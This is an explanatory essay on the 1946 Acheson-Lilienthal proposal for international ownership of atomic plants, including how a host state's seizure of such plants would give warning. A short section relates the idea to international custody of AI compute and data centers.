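# International custody of dangerous facilities as a check on national reconstitution

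## What is international custody, and what was it meant to prevent?

International custody is the ownership and operation of a dangerous facility or stockpile by an international body instead of the state where it is located. The best-known plan for it dates from March 1946, seven months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an agency under the United Nations, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and run every mine and plant a state would need to make atomic bombs. Governments never put the plan into effect, but in recent years several writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have returned to it.

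The plan addressed a problem with any disarmament agreement. After a state gives up a weapon, its scientists and engineers still know how to make it, and the state often keeps the plants as well, because they have peaceful uses. If it changes its mind, or suspects that a rival has, it can start again. Reconstitution means rebuilding a dangerous capability that a state had given up or agreed to limit. The faster a state can do this, the less its neighbours can rely on its promise, and the more reason they have to keep their own means of rebuilding ready.

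### The 1946 report and its authors

James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, set up a committee on 7 January 1946 to study controls on atomic energy. The United Nations was about to create a commission on the subject, and the American delegate would need something to propose. Dean Acheson, Byrnes's under secretary, chaired the committee. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had managed much of American science during the war; General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. At its first meeting, a week later, the committee decided that it could not study safeguards separately from a plan that they would serve. On 23 January it appointed five consultants to write one.

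David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation running dams and power stations, chaired the consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only nuclear scientist among them. The other three came from industry. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a vice president of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. Four of the five had made careers running large technical enterprises, which may help to explain why they proposed an operating company rather than a police force.

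They worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and dated their report 16 March. Most later writers call it the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the two chairmen. In its introduction, the five recall that they at first expected only to list alternatives, with the strengths and limits of each, but agreed on a single plan after a month of study. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, identifies Oppenheimer as the primary author. Byrnes released the report as a basis for public discussion but did not adopt it as policy. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch altered the report's plan before presenting it in June.

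### Fissile material and the American monopoly

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of very heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which split others. With enough of the right material, this becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that uranium is the only substance at all abundant in nature that can sustain one. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, can help produce bomb material, but only where there is already a fair amount of uranium. This limited the materials that had to be controlled. The report notes that protecting the world against atomic bombs would have been vastly more difficult if they could have been made from clay or iron.

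Ordinary uranium will not explode, so a bomb needs fissile material, such as uranium-235 or plutonium, that can sustain its chain reaction. A state can get this material in two main ways. It can enrich uranium, which means using a separation plant to raise the proportion of uranium-235 above its natural level of less than one per cent. Or it can build a reactor, called a "pile" in 1946, in which neutrons turn some of the ordinary uranium into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium in a chemical plant. The reactor also produces a lot of heat, which a power company can use to generate electricity, so the same reactor can supply power to a city and plutonium to a bomb program.

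The United States had followed both routes during the war. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it separated uranium-235 in enormous plants that used vast amounts of electricity. At Hanford, in Washington State, it made plutonium. The United States Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that later took over these sites, expanded production there. The laboratory and workshop at Los Alamos, New Mexico, turned the material into bombs.

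The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with slight changes could solve, any of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing the fissile material and building the weapon. By this test, uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were all dangerous, and the Authority would have had a monopoly on them. States and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, later, generate power from "denatured" material, which nobody could use in a bomb without a difficult separation. The report admitted that new discoveries would shift the line between safe and dangerous, and it made it one of the Authority's duties to keep redrawing that line.

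In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. It also had the plants, the stockpiles, a large skilled workforce and practical know-how, though it shared some of the theory, know-how and raw materials with Britain and Canada. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reduced this monopoly to two elements, knowledge and physical facilities, and argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly on either. It expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, whatever Washington did.

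International control would speed up the change. An international staff cannot run plants that it does not understand, so the United States would have to hand over its secrets in stages. In its letter to Byrnes, printed with the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage of disclosures might save as much as a year for a nation otherwise able to arm itself within five years, though the committee doubted that any such nation existed outside Britain and Canada. Once the plan was in full operation, there would be no atomic secrets.

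This last expectation, that every industrial state would know how to make a bomb, shaped the whole design. An agreement could not depend on states lacking that knowledge, so it could control only ore, plants and fissile material. The expectation also meant that reconstitution would not be possible only for the United States, which could rebuild what it had surrendered. Any other industrial state could start building what it had agreed to forgo, with much the same knowledge.

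### Inspection, removal and custody

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that outlawing the bomb, many people's first reaction to it, would not be enough, because developing atomic energy for peaceful purposes and for bombs involves much of the same work. A state that had renounced bombs could lawfully own a plant full of plutonium, and its neighbours would have only its word that it would not make them. To back up that promise, a treaty can provide for inspection of national plants, for their removal, or for international custody.

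Under inspection, each state keeps its plants and an outside agency checks what goes on in them. This requires the least of governments, but a state that decides to break its promise still has running plants, trained staff and a stock of material, so it can begin reconstitution by giving new orders to its own managers. The consultants unanimously rejected inspection as the sole safeguard, chiefly because they thought rivalry between states would make it fail, though they kept it as one part of their plan.

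Removal means dismantling the plants and forbidding new ones. Its main attraction is delay. A state that wanted bombs would have to start with construction, and the consultants believed that even a state with all the theoretical knowledge would need many years for a full program. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that policymakers of the time ruled out a simple ban on nuclear technology because the world would have lost the benefits along with the dangers. Closing the dangerous plants would eventually have shut down the safe reactors too, because they ran on material that only those plants could produce.

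The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* raised a further worry about prohibition. Atomic weapon design was in its infancy, and if all study of it stopped, nobody could recognise a new danger as it developed. One can add that reconstitution is also a problem under prohibition, because in a world without plants, the first state to finish one faces rivals who have nothing to counter it with.

Under international custody, plants keep operating but an international body owns them. The state where an internationally held facility stands is the host state. Under the 1946 plan, the host state could have taken the electricity or steam that the plant produced, while the Authority owned the plant and the fissile material and ran the plant with its own international staff. This arrangement would not physically stop a determined government. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that a United Nations guard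 could be little more than a token against the forces of the surrounding country. The report treated seizure, meaning a host state's taking of an internationally held facility or stockpile for its own use, as possible and planned for it.

The proposed safeguard was called a "strategic balance", which meant siting plants and stockpiles so that no state would gain an advantage by seizing those on its soil. If a host state seized its plants, the other states would know at once and could turn to similar plants on their own territory. They would also have some warning time, the period between the first clear sign of a seizure and the moment the seizing state has a capability that matters.

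Custody carries a risk that removal avoids, because it places working plants within reach of governments that had never had any. In return, a host has no plants of its own that it could quietly turn to making bombs, and its rivals do not start from nothing. The exchange is worthwhile only if the conversion time (the time needed to turn what has been seized into a usable weapon or dangerous system) is long compared with the response delay (the time other states take to decide on and begin their answer to a seizure). The consultants said more about conversion than about response.

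Around the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, internationalists proposed an early form of custody for aircraft. States would give up their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, and keep only light aircraft (Zaidi, 2021, *Technological Internationalism*). The proposal included airliners because an air force could convert them to military use. *The Shape of Things to Come* (Zaidi, 2021) traces this argument through the British debate. It closely resembles the argument made about reactors fourteen years later.

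Lilienthal came to regret this way of thinking. In lectures at Princeton in February 1963, he described international control as a "Grand Solution" that he and others had reached for because the bomb's power obsessed them. He now thought that atomic energy had never been one problem with one answer. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* quotes the lectures at length. They are a serious criticism of the hopes people attached to the plan, but they do not settle whether a seizure would have alarmed other states and left them able to respond.

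### Why the idea has returned

AI developers depend on compute, the specialised chips and data centers used to train and run AI systems. In a training run, a developer uses many chips together, often for months, to set a system's model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the system, and a thief can copy weights like any other software. But a training run requires hugely expensive equipment and energy, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. That equipment is in a particular building in a particular country, so an international body could in principle own it.

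Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She found that some authors treat the supply of advanced chips much as an earlier generation treated fissile material, and that at least one group explicitly revives the 1946 idea of international control. A closely similar proposal appears in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It would spread a joint project's data centers across the founding countries, half of them in the United States, and give the leadership of every founding member access to a kill switch, a mechanism that lets a party outside a data center disable its chips. The stated purpose is to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centers once the project has succeeded, the kind of seizure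 by a host state considered in 1946.

The comparison between nuclear technology and AI has limits. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, and that knowledge of AI is far more public. Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, adds that nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials, while AI is an amorphous term for something very hard to contain. Another difference that Zaidi and Dafoe list may be the most troublesome for custody. A state that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but nobody can yet identify a level of AI capability beyond which more brings no further advantage. The strategic balance of 1946 rested on the assumption that states with similar plants would be roughly safe from one another. With AI,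 a state that moved first by a few months might keep widening its lead.

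## Why did the 1946 report propose to own dangerous plants rather than inspect them?

The five consultants began with inspection, as most people did. The General Assembly resolution of January 1946, reprinted in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), called for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". The consultants asked a group of experts, which the Manhattan Project had set up under the chemical engineer Manson Benedict, what inspectors could do. The group's answers turned them against inspection as the main safeguard and gave them much of the case for ownership.

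### The case against inspection

Inspectors would have had to confirm that each state used its mines, separation plants and reactors only for peaceful purposes. Benedict's group persuaded the consultants that outsiders could not do this reliably at any single point. A state might divert material at the mine, refinery, separation plant or reactor, and more than one route led from ore to bomb. Inspectors would therefore have had to watch every stage of every route and know as much about each stage as the people running it.

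Inspecting the plants would take a great many inspectors. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to read meters, audit accounts, question staff of every rank, and track where a country's scientists, engineers and probably some of its students were working. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Sooner or later an official would obstruct, threaten or bribe an inspector, or an inspector would accuse an official of doing so. Each incident would become a quarrel about a government's good faith.

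An agency that only inspected would also fall behind technically. Inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory if they don't know the principle it works on, and a state that discovers a cheaper way to enrich uranium has good reason to keep it secret. The consultants concluded that the agency had to do research and run plants itself to be able to recognise new dangers.

The consultants also doubted that good people would take jobs as inspectors. They compared inspectors to the squads that had enforced America's ban on alcohol, and the staff of an operating agency to the able young people then joining the airlines. An engineer skilled enough to spot a disguised enrichment process would probably rather design enrichment processes. Under the consultants' plan, the same engineers would do both jobs. When they visited a nationally owned reactor to advise its operators, they would also see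 what the operators were doing with it.

Later experience has weakened this part of the argument. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, pointed out that the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency were professionals at checking that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An inspectorate can evidently recruit competent specialists. It is less clear whether they can keep up with a government that is determined to deceive them, so the consultants' worry about secret technical advances still has force.

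### Rivalry over uranium

The consultants gave rivalry between states more weight than any of these practical difficulties. Suppose one state has a lawful reactor producing plutonium, and inspectors find nothing wrong with it. A neighbour still knows that this state could turn to bombs quickly, so it builds its own reactor and looks for uranium to fuel it. Each lawful plant gives other states a reason to build another, perhaps in secret, since the consultants thought suspicion was itself a strong incentive to cheat. Inspectors could report on these plants but could do nothing about the fear that led governments to build them.

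Uranium made the problem worse, because geologists knew of rich deposits in only a few places, far fewer than for oil. The United States and Britain were already competing for it. In June 1944 they created the Combined Development Trust, chaired by General Groves, to buy uranium and thorium around the world. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, the Trust bought 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide ore (about 1,560 tonnes) from the Belgian Congo that year. Groves was still with the Trust in 1946, when he sat on the committee that received a plan to put all such ore under international ownership.

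Even allies competed for the raw material needed for atomic energy. In 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall told colleagues that the United States was short of it and that someone had raised the question of tying foreign aid to it. George Kennan, the department's head of policy planning, opposed the idea, according to Department of State records. The department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) describe a meeting that November on negotiating with Britain and Canada for a larger American share of the ore. If friendly governments competed this way, the consultants were probably right that inspectors could not have calmed a competition between hostile ones.

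Under international ownership, no state could lawfully own more mines or plants than another, because no state could own any. Governments would still have argued over where the Authority put its facilities.

### What the Authority would do and what it would leave alone

The Authority's first job would have been to survey the world's uranium and thorium and to own or lease every useful deposit. It would have mined and refined the ore, and sold by-products such as radium and vanadium. Because it would have run both the mines and the plants, it could have made its own auditors' work easier, for instance by passing over deposits that were hard to audit or choosing a separation process that was easy to watch. The consultants wanted it to research atomic explosives so that it would be the first to know of any new way to build a bomb.

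The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considered giving the Authority a complete monopoly on atomic energy but rejected the idea. It expected that industry would resent a monopoly, that the suspicion and deceit it expected from inspection would return in a milder form, and that the Authority's experts would lose touch with experts elsewhere. The report instead reserved only dangerous activities for the Authority, judging them mainly by whether they involved enough material of the right quality to matter for a weapon.

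| Activity | Who could carry it out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Authority only | Every route to a bomb starts with uranium |
| Enriching uranium, making plutonium | Authority only | The product can go into a bomb |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority only | New designs could change what is dangerous |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | States and companies, under licence, with frequent visits | Bomb-makers would first have to purify the fuel |
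| Small research reactors | States and companies, under licence, with few visits | Even a dozen in one country would produce too little material |
| Use of radioactive tracers | Anyone | Tracers are no help in making a bomb |

Power reactors were the most doubtful of the activities the report classed as safe. The consultants themselves called them marginal, and Wu reported in 1972 that nobody had yet shown that denaturing worked in practice.

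Licensed power reactors would also have depended on the Authority's plants for fuel. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt generated in a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt in a dangerous one. If atomic power grew, the Authority would therefore produce roughly half of it, which is a very large business for an international body to run.

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. A weapon designer might find a way to use denatured material, or a physicist might get a chain reaction from another element, and a plant that a state had built lawfully would then become dangerous. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* raises the question of how the Authority could take such an activity back out of national hands, but does not answer it. It suggests only that the charter should sort these decisions into those that needed the approval of governments,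 those that a body like the Security Council could make, and those that the Authority could make alone. A state that relied on its reactors for electricity would not readily agree that they had become dangerous. If reclassification needed its consent, activities would in practice have moved only from the dangerous category to the safe one.

### One plant under two regimes

The consultants' central claim about detection was that under their plan "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If observers learned that a country was running a diffusion plant, for example, they could establish a violation without proving what the plant was for.

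A treaty that relies on inspection lets states enrich uranium for reactor fuel, so the existence of an enrichment plant does not prove that a state is seeking weapons. If the government has declared the plant, inspectors compare the uranium going in with the product and waste coming out, and measure how enriched the product is. If several kilograms are missing, the managers blame a faulty gauge or material stuck in the pipes, and they may be right. The inspectors ask for more records and interviews, and the government objects that they are prying into industrial secrets. Eventually other governments have to judge the owner's intentions from evidence that the owner disputes. If the government never declared the plant, it has broken a reporting rule, but it can declare the plant now and insist that the purpose was always peaceful. In either case, the plant may keep running during the dispute.

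Under ownership, only the Authority may build or run a separation plant, so observers can establish a violation by showing that a building is such a plant and that the Authority does not own it. The Authority can check ownership in its own records, and its engineers are well placed to identify the building because they run such plants. Observers do not need to establish how much uranium is missing or what the government meant to do with the product, because no peaceful explanation would make the plant lawful. Even an unfinished plant would be a violation. In the parallel case of a plutonium reactor, the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats "any move in that direction" by anyone but the Authority as a violation. It also calls the opening of a national uranium mine a "red light", whatever becomes of the ore.

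Suppose that ten states run enrichment plants under an inspection treaty, and that one of them secretly wants bombs. Because all ten have plants, finding one in a particular state leaves the chance that it is the dangerous state at one in ten. If the Authority owned all the plants instead, the nine honest states would have none of their own, so any state caught with one would almost certainly be the tenth. This assumes that honest states comply. A government that didn't trust the Authority to keep its power stations supplied might build a plant as a precaution, so finding a state with a plant would be weaker evidence that it wanted bombs than the consultants hoped.

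### Plants that nobody finds

In both versions of the example, somebody had already found the plant. International ownership makes secret plants easier to find, because a nation cannot hide them within a lawful industry of its own, but the Authority still has to search for them.

The consultants answered that a program running from the mine to the bomb would involve so many large and peculiar undertakings that it "should be impossible to hide". The Authority's staff would work in many countries and meet local scientists. Through its power business, the Authority would also learn where large amounts of electricity were going, which might lead it to a separation plant. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned for access. The consultants admitted that this idea raised many questions,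 and they did not say what would happen if the government refused.

Barnard and colleagues were not always so confident. In an earlier chapter, they accepted that a state might conceal even a vast effort, though they thought the right measures could reduce the danger. They also wrote that separation plants would probably always be as bulky and use as much power as those at Oak Ridge, but that no law of nature required this. Gas centrifuges later allowed states to enrich uranium in much smaller buildings with far less electricity.

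According to Wu, Conant and Groves, two members of Acheson's committee, thought the draft played down inspection too much, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal changed some of the wording, but the tone toward inspection remained negative. Conant and Groves had the stronger argument. Ownership would give the Authority full knowledge of its own plants, but it would need inspectors with a right of access to find anyone else's, and the consultants planned no large-scale inspection except for raw materials.

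John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, doubted that official confirmation of German and Japanese rearmament before the war would have moved other countries to fight. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, after speaking with Oppenheimer on 5 April 1946, he recalled that everyone had known quite well what Germany and Japan were doing, and that the others had not prepared. The consultants had relied on danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid" because they thought these would rouse public opinion. Such signals deprive a reluctant government of the excuse that the facts are uncertain, but Hancock's examples suggest that governments have other excuses.

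### Everything rests on the mines

A hidden separation plant is useless without uranium, so missing one would matter little if the Authority really held all the ore. The consultants therefore made control of raw materials the Authority's first task and the only field in which they wanted systematic inspection. They included thorium in case a fair amount of uranium escaped the Authority's control.

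The 1946 report considered surveying for uranium manageable because the metal, though widespread, seemed to form rich deposits only under special geological conditions. Surveyors could rule out one region after another and would need less access over time, though the Authority would keep the right to return anywhere. Lord Portal, who was in charge of Britain's atomic production, also told Commonwealth leaders in 1946 that his government had a fairly clear picture of where to expect substantial supplies, according to the *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). He added that recent investigations had shown earlier estimates to be optimistic.

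However, Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. Each discovery would have forced the Authority to watch a region it had ruled out. The consultants also wanted the Authority to look for ways to extract uranium from material that contained very little of it. If that research had succeeded, the Authority would have had many more places to watch.

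People who knew mining objected from the start. Fred Searls, the mining engineer on Baruch's delegation, did not believe that anyone could manage all the sources of uranium in the way the consultants proposed. One mining executive warned Baruch that an international administration would upset wages and that its mixture of nationalities would make it very hard to manage. Hancock argued that if a mine produced uranium only as a by-product but was important to a country's economy, the government would not accept international ownership of it.

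The consultants had partial answers. The Authority could lease deposits instead of owning them, and it would pay compensation. They conceded that they had not worked out how much, or which mines should stay open if the world did not need them all. They had in mind uranium mines that also yielded some vanadium or radium, and did not address Hancock's case, in which the uranium was incidental and the country depended on the other metal.

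Baruch's delegation did not insist on international ownership of the mines. Its proposal used the deliberately loose word "dominion" for the Authority's power over raw materials. States and companies would go on mining under the Authority's control, and the Authority would own the uranium and thorium they produced. The UN Commission's report of December 1946 also said that international ownership of mines, and of ore still in the ground, was not mandatory. Acheson had warned Hancock that the Soviet Union would not accept a system that relied mainly on inspection. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, later rejected inspection as incompatible with sovereignty and called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

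The concession on mines probably made the plan easier for Western governments and companies to accept, but it weakened the argument for ownership at its most important point. Once states could mine uranium under licence, a national mine would no longer be a violation in itself. Inspectors would have to work out whether a lawful mine was producing more than its owner declared, the kind of question the consultants had wanted to eliminate. The existence of a national separation plant would still have been a violation, but a state could now have supplied a hidden one with ore it had secretly kept back.

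## How would the seizure of a plant give warning, and how much time would it buy?

A government could hide ore and build a secret plant, hoping that the Authority never noticed, or it could openly send soldiers into an Authority plant on its own soil and use it to make bombs. The consultants relied on the strategic balance to deal with such a seizure, since the other states would have similar plants.

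In early 1946 nobody outside the United States had this protection, because Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were on American soil. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that a government that feared the United States could trust in American peaceful intentions or start a secret program of its own. The consultants thought such a government would feel safer only once the Authority ran the same kinds of dangerous plant in that government's country too.

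They also wanted the arrangement to protect states if the United Nations or the Authority itself collapsed. Every host would then take over its plants at about the same time, so none would have a head start. A seizure is more dangerous because one government chooses when to act and the others have to catch up.

### Recognising a seizure

Barnard and colleagues wrote that any adequate plan had to provide, among other things, unambiguous danger signals early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. They thought interference with an international plant was as clear a sign of danger as anyone could have.

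The plant's international staff would report that the host had thrown them out. The host could hardly claim that it needed electricity, since it was already receiving the plant's power. Even a token guard would make the warning clearer, because the host would have to push foreign soldiers aside to get in and could not easily call that a misunderstanding.

But a host could move in smaller steps. It might station troops around a plant during a riot, supposedly to protect it, then refuse visas to some of the foreign engineers, then insist on having its own officials in the control room. Each step would have an innocent explanation, which governments that preferred not to react could accept. Local employees might also carry material out a little at a time. Other states would then be arguing about motives again, which ownership was supposed to make unnecessary. A charter could reduce the problem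 by listing the acts that counted as a seizure, such as excluding any of the Authority's staff. The consultants left such details to whoever wrote the charter.

### The estimate of a year

The consultants estimated that after a seizure the host would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. They published no calculation. They explained in their introduction that, for security reasons, they had left out some of the facts they had considered, so ordinary readers could not check the figure.

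The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) gave nearly the same number, estimating that a violator would need one year to produce significant numbers of bombs in plants it had illegally seized. The paper names no individual author. The *Army-Navy Journal* carried it on 12 April 1947 as an expression of the department's thinking, and the Air Materiel Command reprinted it that month.

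The consultants treated a year's warning as the minimum, while the War Department thought about a year was the most the United States could expect from any system of control. The department concluded that the country must indefinitely keep its knowledge and industrial capacity to make bombs, as far as the agreement allowed. That conclusion is reasonable, since a year's warning is of little use to a state that cannot rebuild within the year. But if every government reasoned this way, each would keep people and factories on standby for reconstitution.

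The War Department expected that, without an agreement, the United States would be the only country with significant numbers of bombs for perhaps eight to fifteen years. After that, an atomic attack could come without notice. Under an agreement, the United States would dispose of its bombs after about five years and would then have to be ready for atomic war at one year's notice. By these figures, the United States would give up three to ten years of monopoly in exchange for a year's warning for as long as the system lasted.

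Official forecasts about atomic weapons were not very reliable in these years. Wu's study for the U.S. Congress records that in 1945 Bush and Conant expected a Soviet bomb in three to four years, while General Groves thought twenty years much more likely. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The one-year estimate had better evidence behind it, because Americans had built and run plants of the kind it concerned. But neither the consultants nor the War Department stated how many bombs they had in mind or how much material they assumed the host would find in the plant.

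The War Department mentioned one danger that the estimate did not cover. Reactors produce intensely radioactive by-products, and an attacker could scatter these over a city's water supply or an industrial area without an explosion. The department thought a state with atomic power plants might do this with little or no warning.

Countries might already be at war during a year of warning. The *Army-Navy Journal* also printed excerpts from a survey of Navy opinion, probably the one that Brodie (1947) published as *Navy Department Thinking on the Atomic Bomb*. The officers interviewed wanted to prepare for a war in which atomic bombs were used only well after the fighting had begun, and they thought a successful control plan might lead to such a war. A host might seize its plants on the day it invaded a neighbour, and both sides would then try to build bombs while fighting with ordinary weapons.

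### What determines the warning time

A simple formula shows what the estimate depends on:

Time to N bombs = conversion time + (N × material per bomb − seized stock) ÷ monthly output

The expression in brackets is the fissile material the host must still produce after the seizure. Dividing it by the plant's monthly output gives the months of production, and the conversion time is the time needed to turn the last batch into a weapon. If the host seizes enough material for all N bombs, production time is zero and only the conversion time is left.

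Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the host wants 20 bombs, each bomb takes 6 kg of material, the plant makes 10 kg a month, and conversion takes two months. The host needs 120 kg, so if it starts with no stock, it has to run the plant for 12 months and has its twentieth bomb after 14.

| Case | Material still to produce | Production time | Time to 20 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stock, 10 kg a month | 120 kg | 12 months | 14 months |
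| 60 kg in stock | 60 kg | 6 months | 8 months |
| No stock, output doubled to 20 kg a month | 120 kg | 6 months | 8 months |
| 60 kg in stock and output doubled | 60 kg | 3 months | 5 months |
| 120 kg in stock | None | None | 2 months |

A host that already has half the material it needs saves as much time as it would by doubling the plant's output. If it already has all the material, the only delay is the two months of conversion, however slow the plant is.

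The warning time also depends heavily on N. In the first case in the table, the host has its first bomb after just over two and a half months and its fifth after five months. The consultants were thinking of enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, but Japan had surrendered within days of the second bomb. A government might believe that five bombs would frighten its neighbours into giving way, in which case the warning time would be five months.

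The formula overestimates the host's speed in one respect, because it assumes that the plant runs at full output from the first day. The foreign engineers would presumably leave or refuse to work. If the host needed three months to train replacements and restart the plant, every case that involves production would take three months longer.

To keep the warning time long, the consultants proposed that stocks of material suitable for bombs be as small as sensible economics and engineering allowed, and that production plants be as safe as their designers could make them. They also proposed that the Authority dilute or "denature" its stocks as far as practicable. In the formula, smaller stocks leave the host with more material to produce, while a safer plant design lowers its monthly output of usable material or lengthens the time needed to convert it.

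These measures conflicted with the plan's other purpose, developing atomic power. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the Authority would have to build up sizable stocks of denatured material before anyone could run the safer kind of power reactor. The Authority's own plants would also have to grow along with the industry they supplied. If output in one country rose from 10 to 100 kg a month, a host with no stock would have its 20 bombs in a little over three months instead of 14. The Authority could have slowed this by building in more countries instead of enlarging the plants in each, but then more countries would have had plants to seize.

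A working plant also contains some nuclear material at all times. A reactor that has been running has plutonium in its fuel, and a separation plant has uranium at every stage of enrichment. A host that seized either one would get some of this material even if the Authority shipped out the finished product every week.

### The effect of equal plants

Suppose that a second country has the same plants and the same stock as the first, and that its government takes over its plants some months after the seizure, a lag called the response delay. Every term in the formula is the same for both countries, so the second reaches any given number of bombs later than the first by the length of that delay. If the delay is three months, the seizing state has 20 bombs after 14 months and the second country has 20 after 17. A plant makes 30 kg in three months, enough for five bombs, so the seizing state stays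 five bombs ahead for as long as both plants run.

This arithmetic is the basis for the consultants' claim that a seizure need not put other states at a disadvantage. Strictly, they would be at a disadvantage, but for no longer than their governments take to decide how to respond.

Equal plants do not delay the seizing state's first bombs, though. If each country holds 60 kg in stock, the seizing state has ten bombs after two months, before a neighbour that needs three months to decide has even started. The neighbour will have its own ten bombs in the fifth month. The lead is still three months, but during that time the seizing state has at least ten bombs and its neighbour has none, so it can threaten to destroy the neighbour's plants if they start work. With no stock in either country, the seizing state would have only one bomb when its neighbour began. The plan therefore needed both equal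 plants, to keep the lead short, and small stocks, so that other countries could start before the lead became dangerous.

Several hosts acting together could overtake the seizing state. If three other countries had the same plants and no stock, and all three began after three months, they would have 20 bombs between them after nine months, five months before the seizing state reached the same number. A government considering a seizure would have to expect to lose such a race. It might still go ahead if it doubted that the others would act quickly or together.

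A state with no plants on its soil would get the same warning but could do much less with it. Building its own plants would take years, so it would have to depend on the host states. Almost every state would be in this position during the transition, before the Authority had built plants outside the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presented this as reassuring for Americans, because if the plan broke down in those years, the United States would be in a favorable position with the plants on its territory. For the Soviet Union, it would have meant seeing an American seizure clearly but having no plants with which to respond.

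Another difficulty is that the other hosts were supposed to respond to a seizure by seizing the plants on their own territory. According to the report, warning would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". If two countries took over their plants within a few weeks of each other, a third government might not be sure which of them was defending itself, and a false report could lead several governments to expel the Authority's staff at once. A cautious government that saw this risk would hesitate, and the seizing state would gain as many months as the delay lasted.

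### Denaturing and its public correction

Of the supporting measures, denaturing attracted the most attention. According to the consultants' report of 28 March 1946, a bomb-maker would need complex installations to remove the denaturant. These would be smaller than the plants at Oak Ridge or Hanford but would still take a large effort. The consultants estimated that a state diverting the material in one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. A host that seized one of the Authority's own plants would need only a year or so to make many more.

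The details of denaturing were secret, and readers made more of the idea than the consultants had. Denaturing mattered mostly for deciding which reactors states could run for themselves, and the protection against seizure came mainly from the siting of the plants. Time exaggerated when it called the statement on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and wrote that the effectiveness of the whole plan depended on it.

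General Groves then called together a group of Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered. The State Department (1946) published their statement on 9 April, twelve days after the report. Its twelve signers included two of the report's consultants, Oppenheimer and Thomas, and Manson Benedict, whose group had advised the consultants on inspection. The physicist Hans Bethe and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, a discoverer of plutonium, signed too.

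The scientists explained that denaturing means adding another isotope of the same element, whose atoms have the same chemical properties but a different weight. Chemists cannot separate the two by ordinary methods, so a bomb-maker would need a plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge. They thought that building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If such a plant already existed and was ready to run, the delay would be only "some months". They considered it unwise to count on denaturing for as much as a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. In some cases, they added, a bomb-maker could use denatured material as it was, though the bomb would be much less effective.

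The scientists insisted, correctly, that the report had never claimed that denaturing alone was enough. But the report had given the public an estimate of two or three years for misusing denatured reactor fuel, and no shorter estimate for a state that already had a separation plant.

The correction damaged this plan more than the scientists' mild wording suggests. Under the plan, the Authority would put separation plants in several countries. A host that seized one, along with a store of denatured uranium, would be in exactly the position for which the scientists allowed only some months. Denaturing gave the most protection in countries without a separation plant, which were not the countries that others had most reason to fear.

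Suppose the host in the earlier example seizes 60 kg of denatured material and can purify it in four months, while another plant goes on producing 10 kg a month. By the sixth month the host has 60 kg of purified material and 60 kg of new material, and it reaches 20 bombs after eight months, the same as if the stock had not been denatured. Denaturing does delay the earlier bombs, with the tenth coming after six months instead of two. For the stock to be no help toward the twentieth bomb, purification would have to take a year, by which time the plant would have produced the full 120 kg anyway.

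### Present-day figures

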